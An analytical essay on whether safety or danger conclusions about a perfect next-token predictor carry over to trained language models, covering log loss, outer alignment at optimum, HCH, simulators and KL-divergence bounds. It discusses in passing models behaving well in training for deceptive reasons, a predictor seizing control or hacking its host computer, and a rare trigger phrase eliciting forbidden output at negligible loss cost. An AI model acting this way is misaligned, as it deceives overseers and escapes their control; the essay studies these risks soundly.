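# Do alignment guarantees about a perfect predictor hold for models that never become one?

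## Prediction loss, its optimum and alignment at the optimum

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train a neural network to do this by giving it very large amounts of existing text and adjusting it, at each point, to put more probability on the word or word fragment (a *token*) that actually comes next. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Developers train base models further to make chatbots and agents.

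The goal of next-token prediction is simple enough that researchers can work out what a perfect predictor would do without building one. In several AI safety arguments, they conclude that the predictor with the lowest possible loss would be safe (or dangerous), then apply that conclusion to the models people train. No trained model reaches the lowest possible loss, so that last step needs a separate argument. It also needs a clear definition of "lowest possible", which is not fully settled.

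### Log loss and its floor

The usual training score is *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in *nats*. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.69, 0.01 gives about 4.6, and 0 gives an infinite loss.

Suppose that only two continuations are possible, "yes" and "no", and that the source of the text writes "yes" with probability 0.7. A model outputs 0.6. Its expected loss is

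$$-0.7\ln 0.6 - 0.3\ln 0.4 \approx 0.6325.$$

A model that outputs 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.6109, and no other output does better: the slope of the expected loss at an output $q$ is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$. So even the best predictor pays 0.6109 nats per token here, because the source itself is random. That floor is the *entropy* of the source. The other 0.0216 nats come from the model's error, and they are the *KL divergence* from the true distribution to the model's, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. The same split holds for any number of possible tokens, with $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's:

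$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The *prediction optimum* is therefore the true conditional distribution of the source, and a model's *loss gap*, its distance above the floor, is exactly its KL divergence. (The gap is lopsided. An output of 0.8 misses the truth by the same ten points as 0.6 but costs 0.0282 nats.)

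In running text there is such a gap at every position, and the overall gap is an average over contexts, weighted by how often the source produces each one. To reach the exact optimum, the model has to be right in every context that could occur, however small its weight. Above the optimum the weights matter a great deal, because an error in a rare context adds very little to the average. Even at the optimum, the loss doesn't constrain the model in contexts the source never produces.

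The optimum also matches the source of the text, including its errors. If the people who wrote the text got a certain sum wrong 30% of the time, the perfect predictor puts 30% of its probability on wrong answers.

### Why trained models miss it

Limited capacity is one cause. A network may be too small to tell apart two equally common contexts, where the source writes "yes" 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. It must then give both the same probability of "yes". The best choice is 0.7, which is wrong in both contexts and leaves an average gap of about 0.10 nats. More data or longer training won't reduce this gap. Such a network is at its *capacity-limited optimum*, the lowest loss that its architecture and compute budget allow.

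Finite training data can keep even a network with more than enough capacity from reaching the prediction optimum. If a source writes "yes" 70% of the time, ten samples from it will contain exactly six "yes" answers about one time in five. On those ten samples, an output of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.673, while the true probability, 0.7, has an average loss of 0.696. A developer who minimises training loss here therefore moves the network away from the prediction optimum.

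Imperfect optimisation can also keep a model from reaching the optimum. Training proceeds by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each lower the loss a little. If a network's output starts at 0.5 and is moving towards 0.7, but the developer's budget runs out when it reaches 0.6, it stays at 0.6. In a large network, there is also no guarantee that the adjustments lead to the best available setting. Too little data and too little training gave the same wrong output in these examples, so the loss gap alone isn't enough to identify its cause.

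### Hubinger's definition

Safety researchers often divide the alignment of a trained model into two problems. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Evan Hubinger described *outer alignment* as the problem of matching the loss function to the goal people have in mind. He distinguished the loss function from the objective the model learns to follow, and the problem of matching those two is called *inner alignment*.

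It isn't obvious that one can judge a loss function by itself, because the model that comes out also depends on the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Hubinger's solution was to look only at models that minimise the loss completely. In the definition that Lukas Finnveden takes up in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a loss function counts as *outer aligned at optimum* when all models that reach its lowest possible value are aligned with our goals. Hubinger's gloss on "aligned" is that they are at least trying to do what we want. For a loss function $L$:

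$$\text{every } M \in \arg\min_{M'} L(M') \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

Hubinger lets $M'$ range over all functions and assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited data. These assumptions rule out all the causes of error above. He also requires every model with the lowest loss to be aligned, so if several models tie and one is hostile, the loss function fails.

The word "trying" makes the definition more lenient, because a model can be aligned at the optimum and still give wrong answers. A reader asked Hubinger why he needed the word, since a literally optimal model would surely succeed. He replied that he was happy with a model that merely tries. He was thinking of an idealised tree of people, each of whom can consult further copies of the tree. A model that imitated this tree perfectly would still make benign mistakes, because people do, and he wanted to count it as aligned anyway.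 By the same reasoning, the 30% of sums that a perfect predictor of human text gets wrong don't by themselves make it misaligned.

Hubinger also granted that practical training basically never reaches perfect loss. He cared about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted from it once they optimize hard for it. If a loss function is known to be aligned at its optimum, optimizing harder can't break the connection there. He was explicit that this doesn't guarantee an aligned model, because a model that hasn't reached the optimum may have learned only a proxy for the goal, or may behave well in training for deceptive reasons.

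### Optimal on what, and given what?

The source from the earlier example writes "yes" 70% of the time, and six of the ten examples in the training set are "yes". If the next token will be "no", the following five outputs are each optimal in some reasonable sense.

| Sense of "optimal" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Right about the very token that comes next | 0 |
| Equal to the source's true probability | 0.70 |
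| Lowest loss on the ten training examples | 0.60 |
| Bayesian update on the examples from a flat prior | 0.58 |
| Bayesian update from a prior worth 100 earlier examples, 70 of them "yes" | 0.69 |

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a reasoner holds before seeing data, and Bayes' rule uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. The last two rows show different results from applying the rule correctly to the same ten examples.

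This ambiguity was central to a dispute about two real proposals. One would train a model purely on science and engineering questions, and the other would extract knowledge from a predictor's internals. Hubinger had argued that both were probably misaligned at optimum. Both rely on prediction, and he took optimal prediction to be Bayesian inference on a *universal prior*, which covers all computable hypotheses and favours those with short programs. Some researchers think that such a prior gives weight to malign hypotheses, a concern discussed in a later section.

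Finnveden answered that the argument would also count against the imitation schemes that Hubinger favoured. Imitating a person means predicting what the person will do and then doing it, so if prediction were misaligned at optimum, those schemes would be too. He also observed that different universal priors yield different predictions, so they can't all be optimal. In a footnote, Hubinger required optimal loss on every data point that the model ever encounters. By that standard, the optimal prior is whichever one does best on the actual data, and a model that answers every question correctly can't use its answers to steer anyone, because changing an answer would make it wrong. The same is true when the model gives probabilities instead of single answers, since any departure from the true distribution has a positive KL divergence.

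Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave a shorter argument for the same conclusion in the comments. Inference from a universal prior is a learning process, whereas the definition concerns the end point of learning. With infinite data the malign hypotheses lose their influence, and the worry was always about what happens after a finite amount. Finnveden's critics in the thread suspected that he had reached his conclusion by changing the definition. He conceded that he was mostly clarifying terminology, but maintained that the existing definition already implied it.

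I think Finnveden is right about the definition. Defining an optimal model as "correct on everything it meets" gives a strong guarantee, but as he says, it is very hard to tell whether a model is optimal. One that predicts well on all the training and validation data may still sacrifice accuracy after deployment. A model that is "best given finite data" is closer to what a developer could hope to build, but its guarantee depends on the prior.

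The distribution must also be specified. Hubinger meant "unlimited data" to include all the inputs a model receives in deployment, but developers only have training data. The difference is large for a base model, because the text on the internet is a tiny fraction of what someone could type as a prompt. Finnveden gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the prompt "Hi I'm Lukas and…". When a person labels data, we can ask how that person would have answered a different input, with the rest of the world unchanged. GPT-3 has no such labeller, so its task is to infer what sort of source would have produced the prompt and what that source would write next. In the notation of causal inference, the labelled case concerns $p(y \mid do(x))$, where someone sets the input by hand, and the base model's case concerns $p(y \mid x)$, where the input is evidence about the world. Defining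 the right answer for every prompt therefore requires a hypothetical process that generates far more text than exists.

Finnveden considers three such processes and is not fully satisfied with any of them. The first is to condition a universal prior on the training data, but if that prior is malign, almost nothing counts as outer aligned. The second is to ask how humans would generalise if they became very good at predicting the text, but the definition is meant to cover models far beyond human performance. The third, which he prefers, is to start from some past moment and consider every future that quantum randomness allows, weighted by physical probability. He then keeps only the futures that by 2020 contain a model with GPT-3's architecture and training data, and takes the unused validation text in those futures as the distribution. He calls this contrived. A commenter replied that it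 would require a theory of quantum gravity, and that only the human option looked feasible.

Even a fixed distribution doesn't settle the matter when predictions change what they predict. Suppose that people act on a published forecast, so that an event happens 99% of the time if the forecast gives it a probability of at least 0.5, and 30% of the time otherwise. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.3 are then both perfectly accurate, with a KL divergence of zero. But the expected loss is 0.056 nats for the forecast of 0.99 and 0.611 for the forecast of 0.3, because the forecast changes the entropy of the outcome, which sets the minimum expected loss. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a resulting conflict of interest, in which an agent that optimises predictive accuracy has an incentive to push the person it advises towards more predictable actions. Predictions can also affect outcomes in practice.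 *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* discusses forecasts of unemployment, where a prediction of high risk can fulfil itself, and of pneumonia, where a prediction of low risk can mislead triage and so defeat itself.

Finnveden accepts that prediction may be outer misaligned in such cases. For ordinary supervised training, though, he would define the optimum as correctly predicting every word the model is asked to predict, not as the smallest total loss over the history of the world. A model that minimised the total might seize control to feed itself easy questions, but it would gain nothing by doing so under his definition. This definition too is incomplete, because it ignores any effect a model has through channels other than its official output. Two models could give identical predictions while one of them also hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger would count every such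 channel as part of the output, whereas Finnveden prefers to leave side channels out of the definition and deal with them separately.

The most far-reaching objection in the thread is that prediction is not a well-defined target. Even with a fixed loss function, the commenter argued, one needs a prior to have an expected loss to minimise, so the question should be whether a particular combination of loss and prior is aligned at its optimum. The commenter then considered the reply that the target could be the average loss on the data the model will actually encounter, with training as an imperfect proxy for it. Prediction then does look outer aligned, at least in the weak sense of not being malign. But the commenter concluded that "prediction is the whole inner alignment problem", because all the difficulty now lies in predicting well enough on data nobody has yet seen.

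The prediction optimum is the true conditional distribution on the data that the model will meet, and a trained model has a somewhat higher loss. The *transfer claim* is that a model close to the optimum in loss shares the optimum's safety properties, or its dangers. The question is what else must be true for the safety of the optimum to imply the safety of a particular trained model.

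## What is claimed about the perfect predictor, and whether it describes real models

People have described the perfect predictor as a system with no goals of its own, as an endless committee of people answering questions, and as a superhuman intelligence that need not think like us. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the committee description applies to a special training scheme and the other two concern different properties of the same text predictor.

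### A simulator, not an agent

In the essay *Simulators* (2022), Janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture, asked what a language model would become if training fully achieved its objective. Janus answered that it would do conditional inference over the distribution of its data, which is another way of describing the perfect predictor. Janus also claimed that such a system isn't an *agent*, meaning something that chooses its outputs because of their consequences.

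A developer generates text with a predictor by drawing one token from its probabilities, adding it to the prompt and repeating. Janus compared the predictor in this loop to the laws of physics, which determine how a scene unfolds but have no goals, though the people in the scene may have them. Janus called the predictor a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*. The same predictor can generate a villain's plot against the hero and then the villain's downfall.

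Janus argued that no single goal describes a perfect predictor well. The training text records people with incompatible goals, most of whom pursue them badly, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't anyone's action. When the text so far leaves the next token uncertain, log loss rewards a model for spreading its probability over the plausible tokens, whereas a system that pursues a goal has no general reason to act more randomly when it is unsure. Janus concluded that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to a limit set by the predictor's own power.

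This is a fairly weak safety claim. A perfect predictor would continue a poisoner's diary with all the poisoner's skill, so its lack of goals doesn't make its text harmless. Readers also often leave out Janus's condition that the description holds for a model that has learned the prediction objective itself, not some other aim that happened to predict well in training. Janus noted that many different rules could fit the training data equally well but diverge on new inputs.

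### A tree of humans

Hubinger's claim concerns a scheme for training a model to imitate people. The scheme's optimum is *HCH* ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a construction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that same person would answer if they had the machine too. This expands into the endless tree of people that Hubinger had in mind when he allowed an aligned model to make benign mistakes.

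Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes how a developer might train towards it. Let $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ stand for a person answering questions with access to a model $M$. The developer trains $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. The improved model then makes the person more capable, which gives $M$ a better target to imitate, and the process repeats. It comes to rest only when

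$$M = \mathrm{Amp}(M),$$

so that the model answers exactly as a person with access to the model would. HCH is that fixed point. Hubinger calls the scheme *imitative amplification*.

He argues that it is safe because the limit consists entirely of people. Developers can choose and instruct them, so all the optimisation power should come from humans rather than from a process nobody controls. He grants that the people in the tree could carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, but argues that anyone can at least reason about the parts of the tree and how they interact.

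In a footnote, Hubinger notes that reaching HCH would take an infinitely large model, unlimited data and unlimited training. A comment under Christiano's definition similarly points out that if each level is a learned prediction of the level below, the full tree needs infinitely many rounds of training, so developers can only approximate it. Since a safe optimum doesn't guarantee a safe model, Hubinger wants a person, helped by an earlier version of the model, to inspect the current version for deception during training.

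The replies to Hubinger widened the claim from imitating people to prediction in general. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* considers whether an optimal predictor might suspect that it was in a simulation and change its answers. Finnveden wanted the definition of outer alignment at optimum to treat whether the model is in a simulation as a fixed fact about its environment, which an optimal model is expected to know. An optimal model that isn't in a simulation would then act as if it isn't. This removes the danger at the optimum by stipulation, but a real model with incomplete knowledge could still get the fact wrong. Finnveden assigns that remaining problem to inner alignment.

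### A superhuman predictor

*Simulators* also argues, more alarmingly, that a model can learn to do things that even the most capable person in its dataset could not, a claim that *The Limit of Language Models* takes up. Text carries information about the world. "Dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. Recorded text also includes measurements, log files and experimental results, and a model that predicted all of it perfectly would have to capture the processes that produced it. The essay therefore expects text prediction, unlike hard training on a game such as Go, to lead to superintelligence in the limit, and concludes that prediction isn't an inherently safe target.

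The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the simplest argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). ("GPT" is the name of OpenAI's series of language models.) Suppose a web page lists products of two 100-digit primes, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer for numbers much larger than these. There are about $4 \times 10^{97}$ primes of that length, so a model that can only guess among them has a loss of about 225 nats on the first factor. A perfect predictor has a loss of at most 0.69 nats, because it may not know which of the two factors comes first.

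Yudkowsky used the example to show that a predictor may need far more intelligence than the source it predicts. He didn't expect GPT to find the factors when the primes are large. He also gave other examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that its authors may have been unable to foresee. An author may spend hours on a passage that a network has to predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token. A perfect predictor also has to predict which mistakes each person will make. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

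He concluded that the task is harder than being a human and that, since it is both different and harder, it would be surprising if GPTs "ended up thinking the way humans do". The first conclusion is about doing the task perfectly, whereas the second is about the models people train.

The argument works as an answer to the belief that human text limits a model to human intelligence. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post reported hearing this belief from skilled Google engineers, who dropped it after seeing a similar example about *hashes*, which are easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse. Posts on the forum LessWrong still linked to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in May 2026.

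An exchange about chess in the same thread shows that superhuman prediction doesn't automatically give superhuman output. One commenter imagined an advanced GPT trained only on games between humans. It might model the world champion's psychology brilliantly, but it would play like a human, and a chess program such as Stockfish would easily beat it. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that text often states outcomes before the events that led to them. If game records name the winner before the moves, a user could prompt for a game that White wins and get superhuman play.

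Shlomi's trick does help, though by how much depends on the data. Suppose that human players in some position find the best move 10% of the time and go on to win 90% of those games, and that they win 45% of the games in which they play something else. When the prompt states that this player wins, a perfect predictor puts

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.45} \approx 0.18$$

on the best move. The prompt nearly doubles its chance, and similar gains can recur on later moves. But the predictor is still describing how humans win, and most human winners in this position didn't find the best move.

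### Christiano's and Kulveit's replies

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted the whole description of the limit. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, that it may well think in very unhuman ways, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he wrote that the loss function alone doesn't determine whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *via* predicting it.

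In the first case, the model works out how the world is and uses the answer to predict the text. In the second, it has learned the steps that people write down when they reason, and it reaches right answers by reproducing them, for the same reason that people do. Christiano suggested comparing how well a model does when it predicts the outcome of a news story directly with how well it does when it predicts a person thinking step by step about what will happen next. If the second method does better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human thought. He believed that each method was better in some ways, since the model also has a great deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

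This question hardly matters for a perfect predictor, which must already be smart enough to foresee the person's conclusion and would gain only a little extra computation from writing out the steps. But Christiano expected AI to be transformative "well before approaching that limit", so how the first transformative models think is an empirical question.

Christiano also doubted that a task's difficulty means much when a model performs far below the maximum. His example was a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Perfect play requires breaking RSA, so by that standard the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player can win a third of the rounds by guessing at random. Similarly, Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than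 reaching human performance on the human task.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that text prediction has no ceiling at human intelligence but thought that much of Yudkowsky's reasoning was wrong. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and without limits on resources that task is as hard as predicting the internet. He pointed out that some people's sensory input includes data from the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also says that humans predict the next piece of sensory data at the same level where an AI predicts the next token. If an unlimited prediction task implied unhuman thinking, then humans would think in unhuman ways too.

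Kulveit argues that the differences between humans and GPTs lie in their data, architecture and limits. Both have limited resources and have to use them where they reduce error most. This changes the argument about human mistakes, because the way to predict a systematic mistake with the fewest resources is often to reproduce the process that causes it, which would make the model think more like a person. Random mistakes take too many resources to predict, so a limited model would mostly fail to predict them. The same pressure could also produce a very unhuman method where that takes fewer resources. Kulveit compared predicting a model's future from its loss function to predicting a person's future from their wish to predict the lottery, which may be real but is very little evidence of what they will manage to do.

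In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said he had meant only that being a human isn't enough to solve GPT's task. Kulveit didn't see how to rank GPT's task against the human's without specifying a level of performance for each, since neither a human nor GPT-4 would match the other at the other's task.

Yudkowsky is right about the ceiling, and neither critic disputes it. But his conclusion about how GPTs will think doesn't follow from the optimum, because a model can improve at a hard task in many different ways and stop far short of perfect performance.

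### Four inferences

The texts above contain four different inferences from the optimum, often more than one in the same paragraph. Each inference has a version that supports alarm and one that supports reassurance.

| Inference | As an argument for danger | As an argument for safety |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum shows what the objective doesn't rule out | Log loss sets no ceiling at human ability | Log loss doesn't require a model to have goals |
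| Training moves a model towards the optimum | Each improvement brings a superhuman mind closer | Each improvement makes an imitation of people more faithful |
| A model near the optimum in loss is near it in behaviour | A low-loss model has most of the perfect predictor's abilities | A model with a low loss at imitating HCH acts like HCH |
| More compute will bring models to the optimum | Scaling ends in superintelligence | Scaling removes the remaining errors |

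A correct description of the optimum for a stated source of text is enough to show what the objective doesn't rule out. For example, the list of primes shows that log loss keeps rewarding a model for improving beyond human ability. A perfect predictor without goals shows that low loss doesn't require goals, but it doesn't show that low loss excludes them, because a model with goals of its own could make the same predictions and get the same loss.

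A falling loss does not show that a model is approaching the optimum in a particular respect, because a particular property can fail to improve along with the average. Suppose that 99% of the questions put to an imitation of HCH are ordinary and 1% are dangerous. During training, the KL divergence falls from 0.10 to 0.05 nats on ordinary questions but rises from 0.05 to 1.00 on dangerous ones. The loss gap falls from 0.0995 to 0.0595, so the model is much closer to HCH on average, even though it is much further away on the dangerous questions. Abilities can also fail to appear as the loss falls. In Christiano's encrypted game, a player who understands RSA slightly better still wins a third of the rounds, so training does not reward the first steps towards breaking it.

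The transfer claim is that a model with low loss will behave like the perfect predictor. It needs a bound on how far the behaviour in question can differ, given the gap between the two losses, on the inputs people will actually use. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out why loss averaged over tokens is a poor guide to this difference. In a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", people care whether the model knows the country, but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

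With HCH, errors can also grow from round to round, because each round of training copies the results of the one before. Suppose a model imitating a person working alone gives a bad answer 1% of the time, every later round adds another 1%, and each person asks three sub-questions and can be misled by any bad reply. The share of bad answers can then reach 4% in the second round, 13% in the third and 40% in the fourth. People may notice bad replies and correct them, in which case the errors needn't grow. But whether they do depends on how they handle the model's mistakes, which can't be learned from the perfect tree because it contains no such mistakes.

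More compute will bring models to the optimum only if the architecture can represent it, the data determine it, and the necessary resources exist. *The Limit of Language Models* grants that models may never reach the theoretical upper bound in practice, since both the architecture and the variety of the data limit what a model learns. It adds that much of human knowledge was never written down, and that the text people did write may fit several possible universes. Some parts of the optimum look permanently out of reach. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that could listen to someone making up nonsense words and give 20% probability to the exact word that comes next. Kulveit thought this would take so much data and computation that it lies far beyond superintelligence. If Christiano is right about timing, the first models powerful enough to transform society would arrive long before the optimum, so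 we could infer little about them even from a trend that did lead there.

Applying a conclusion about a perfect predictor to a trained model requires a further premise about how the model departs from perfection, whether the conclusion is about safety or danger. Hubinger's argument establishes, at most, that a perfect imitation of HCH, a well-instructed tree of people, is safe. To conclude that a trained imitation is safe, one must also know that its departures from HCH aren't harmful. Yudkowsky's argument establishes that a perfect predictor of internet text is superhuman. To conclude that a trained predictor is superhuman, or that it thinks in alien ways, one must also know that its departures from perfection don't remove those features. Anyone who dismisses Yudkowsky's predictor because real models are nowhere near perfect therefore needs a reason other than Hubinger's argument to trust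 a trained imitation of HCH.

Arguments for danger and for safety rely on the same kind of premise, but the argument for safety requires a stronger form of it. A model can be dangerous with only a fraction of the perfect predictor's abilities. To be as safe as HCH, it must avoid every departure from HCH's behavior that could cause serious harm, even in contexts too rare to affect its loss.

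## How much bad behaviour a small gap in loss allows

For log loss, a few lines of algebra show that the gap between a model's loss and the perfect predictor's loss puts an upper limit on the probability that the model does something the perfect predictor never does.

For a single prompt, let $P(x)$ be the probability that the source continues it with the whole output $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the model's probability for the same output. Let $E$ be a set of outputs that the source never produces, and so a perfect predictor never produces either, such as working poison recipes when the source always refuses to give them. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the model produces an output in $E$, and let $\delta$ be the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ over the whole output.

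The KL divergence is a sum over outputs that the source can produce. Whatever probability the model puts on $E$ therefore affects $\delta$ only by being missing elsewhere. Outside $E$, the model has a total probability of $1-\varepsilon$ to distribute. Dividing $Q$ by $1-\varepsilon$ there gives a proper distribution, $Q'$, and

$$\delta=\sum_{x\notin E}P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,Q'(x)}=-\ln(1-\varepsilon)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q')\;\ge\;-\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

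Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon\le 1-e^{-\delta}.$$

No tighter bound follows from $\delta$ alone, because a model can reach this one by copying the source exactly with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise writing something from $E$. Its $Q'$ then equals $P$, so the last KL term is zero and the gap is exactly $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$.

With $\delta=0.01$, the model can produce $E$ in up to 1% of its outputs. When $\delta$ is small, the permitted rate is almost equal to $\delta$, so a gap ten times smaller permits a rate about ten times lower. The permitted rate is zero only if the gap is zero.

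The result hardly changes if the source produces $E$ very rarely instead of never. If the source produces $E$ once in a million outputs, a gap of 0.01 nats still allows the model to produce it in just under 1% of outputs, about 10,000 times as often. This is because log loss averages over the source's outputs, which are almost never in $E$. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, averages over the model's outputs, and it is infinite if the model gives any probability to an output that the source never produces. A finite bound on it would therefore rule out such outputs completely, but training on log loss doesn't provide one.

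### Accumulation over tokens

The gap $\delta$ covers a whole output, but developers usually report loss per token. To find $\delta$, they can add up the KL divergences at each token, each averaged over the text that the source writes before that token. A gap of 0.01 nats per token over 100 tokens gives $\delta=1$, which allows the model to produce $E$ with probability up to 63%.

One model that reaches this limit has a 0.995% chance at every token of switching permanently to a bad continuation. This adds 0.01 nats to its loss on each token, and it has a 37% chance of getting through all 100 tokens without switching. Nothing it writes after a switch affects its loss, because the source never produces text that begins that way. Another model could have the same average loss by making its whole error on the first token, which adds 1 nat, and predicting perfectly from then on.

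| Gap per token (nats) | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |

These are upper limits on how often the model produces $E$. A model with the same gap may never produce $E$ if its only errors are slightly wrong probabilities for ordinary words.

### Rare inputs

A developer averages loss over many prompts, so a model can also concentrate its failures on a few of them. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a certain phrase, and the model produces $E$ on those prompts with probability 99.9999%. (At exactly 100%, its loss would be infinite.) Its gap on these prompts is $\ln 10^6\approx 13.8$ nats, which averages to 0.0000138 nats per output over all prompts.

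If the model's total gap is 0.01 nats per output, this failure accounts for about 1/700 of it. A developer who fixed it would see almost no change in the loss. Random testing doesn't help much either, because there is a 37% chance that a million random prompts never include the phrase.

The harm from the failure depends on how often people type the phrase after the model is released, and someone who discovers the phrase can type it every time. The training loss stays the same however often users type it.

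### The size of the real gap

Nobody can measure a language model's gap directly, because nobody knows the entropy of text. Researchers estimate it from *scaling laws*, curves that they fit to the losses of many trained models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant is the estimated floor, which they describe as the "entropy of natural text". The second term is the cost of a network's limited size, and the third is the cost of limited data and training.

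Chinchilla, their best-known model, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its second term is 0.083 and its third is 0.163, so the gap is about 0.25 nats per token. With that gap, the bound on $E$ passes 50% by the third token. After 100 tokens, $\delta$ is about 25, and the bound is so close to 100% that it rules out almost nothing.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it was unreliable even for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and refitted the same formula. They found a floor of 1.82, which puts Chinchilla's gap at about 0.16. The original fit was inaccurate because the optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding the published exponents added to the error.

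*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives a more recent estimate for much stronger models. It measures loss on web text from August 2026 in nats per byte, so that models with different tokens can be compared. It estimates a floor of 0.317, and the best base model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, a gap of about 0.016 nats per byte. At that gap, the bound passes 50% after 42 bytes, or about eight English words. If 100 tokens take up roughly 400 bytes, $\delta$ is about 6.6 and the model could produce $E$ 99.9% of the time.

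Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that floors between 0.260 and 0.334 fit their data acceptably, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.074 nats per byte. The fit alone allowed floors up to 0.352, which is impossible because DeepSeek's model had already achieved a lower loss, so they capped the range at the lowest loss they had measured. That cap automatically makes the smallest possible gap zero, so the zero isn't evidence that the model might be perfect.

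A fitted floor is a fragile extrapolation to infinite size and infinite data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve the standard method returned. Estimates of the compute a model would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 across the most extreme of these curves.

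The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares two formulas fitted to losses on program code, one with a substantial floor and one with a floor close to zero. The paper defends the low floor on the grounds that a long enough stretch of code usually occurs only once in the data, so only one continuation follows it. But that gives the entropy of one finite collection of text. A perfect predictor has to allow for the other ways the programmer could have continued.

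Even the lowest possible loss depends on how much text the model can see. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that the entropy of English levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), it keeps falling for at least 10,000 characters in many kinds of text.

Despite this uncertainty, all the central estimates of the gap are far too large for the bound to give useful protection over a paragraph. Real models don't produce forbidden text every eight words, so most of their gap must come from other errors. We can learn this only by reading what the models write, because the loss is equally compatible with the bad mixture.

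### Long sequences of actions

The bound applies to a finished model. Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to copy a demonstrator's actions, have also studied how errors grow when the system acts for a long time. Text generation is a special case in which each token is an action.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reviews a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitator picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters, then over $T$ steps it makes a first mistake with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. That mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, as when an imitation driver drifts off the road, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach about $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and 100 steps, that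 is one mistake per run, compared with 0.01 if the imitator could recover at once.

This result requires only an error rate measured on the situations the demonstrator encounters and a limit on the penalty for each step. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the quadratic growth can occur, even in an environment with only three states. If the imitator can recover from mistakes and can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations it reaches itself, other training methods reduce the growth to linear.

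Foster and colleagues showed that log loss can avoid the quadratic growth without such extra questions. The older analysis starts with an average error per step and multiplies by the length. But minimising log loss over all the steps is the same as fitting the probability of whole sequences, so standard statistical results apply to a whole sequence at once. They measured the difference by the squared *Hellinger distance*, $D^2=\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)})^2$. With $n$ independent demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, training gives

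$$D^2\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. The length of the sequence doesn't appear. Since the probability of an event that the demonstrator never causes is at most $D^2$, this also limits $E$. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, the imitator produces $E$ at most 0.37% of the time, whether a demonstration lasts ten steps or 10,000.

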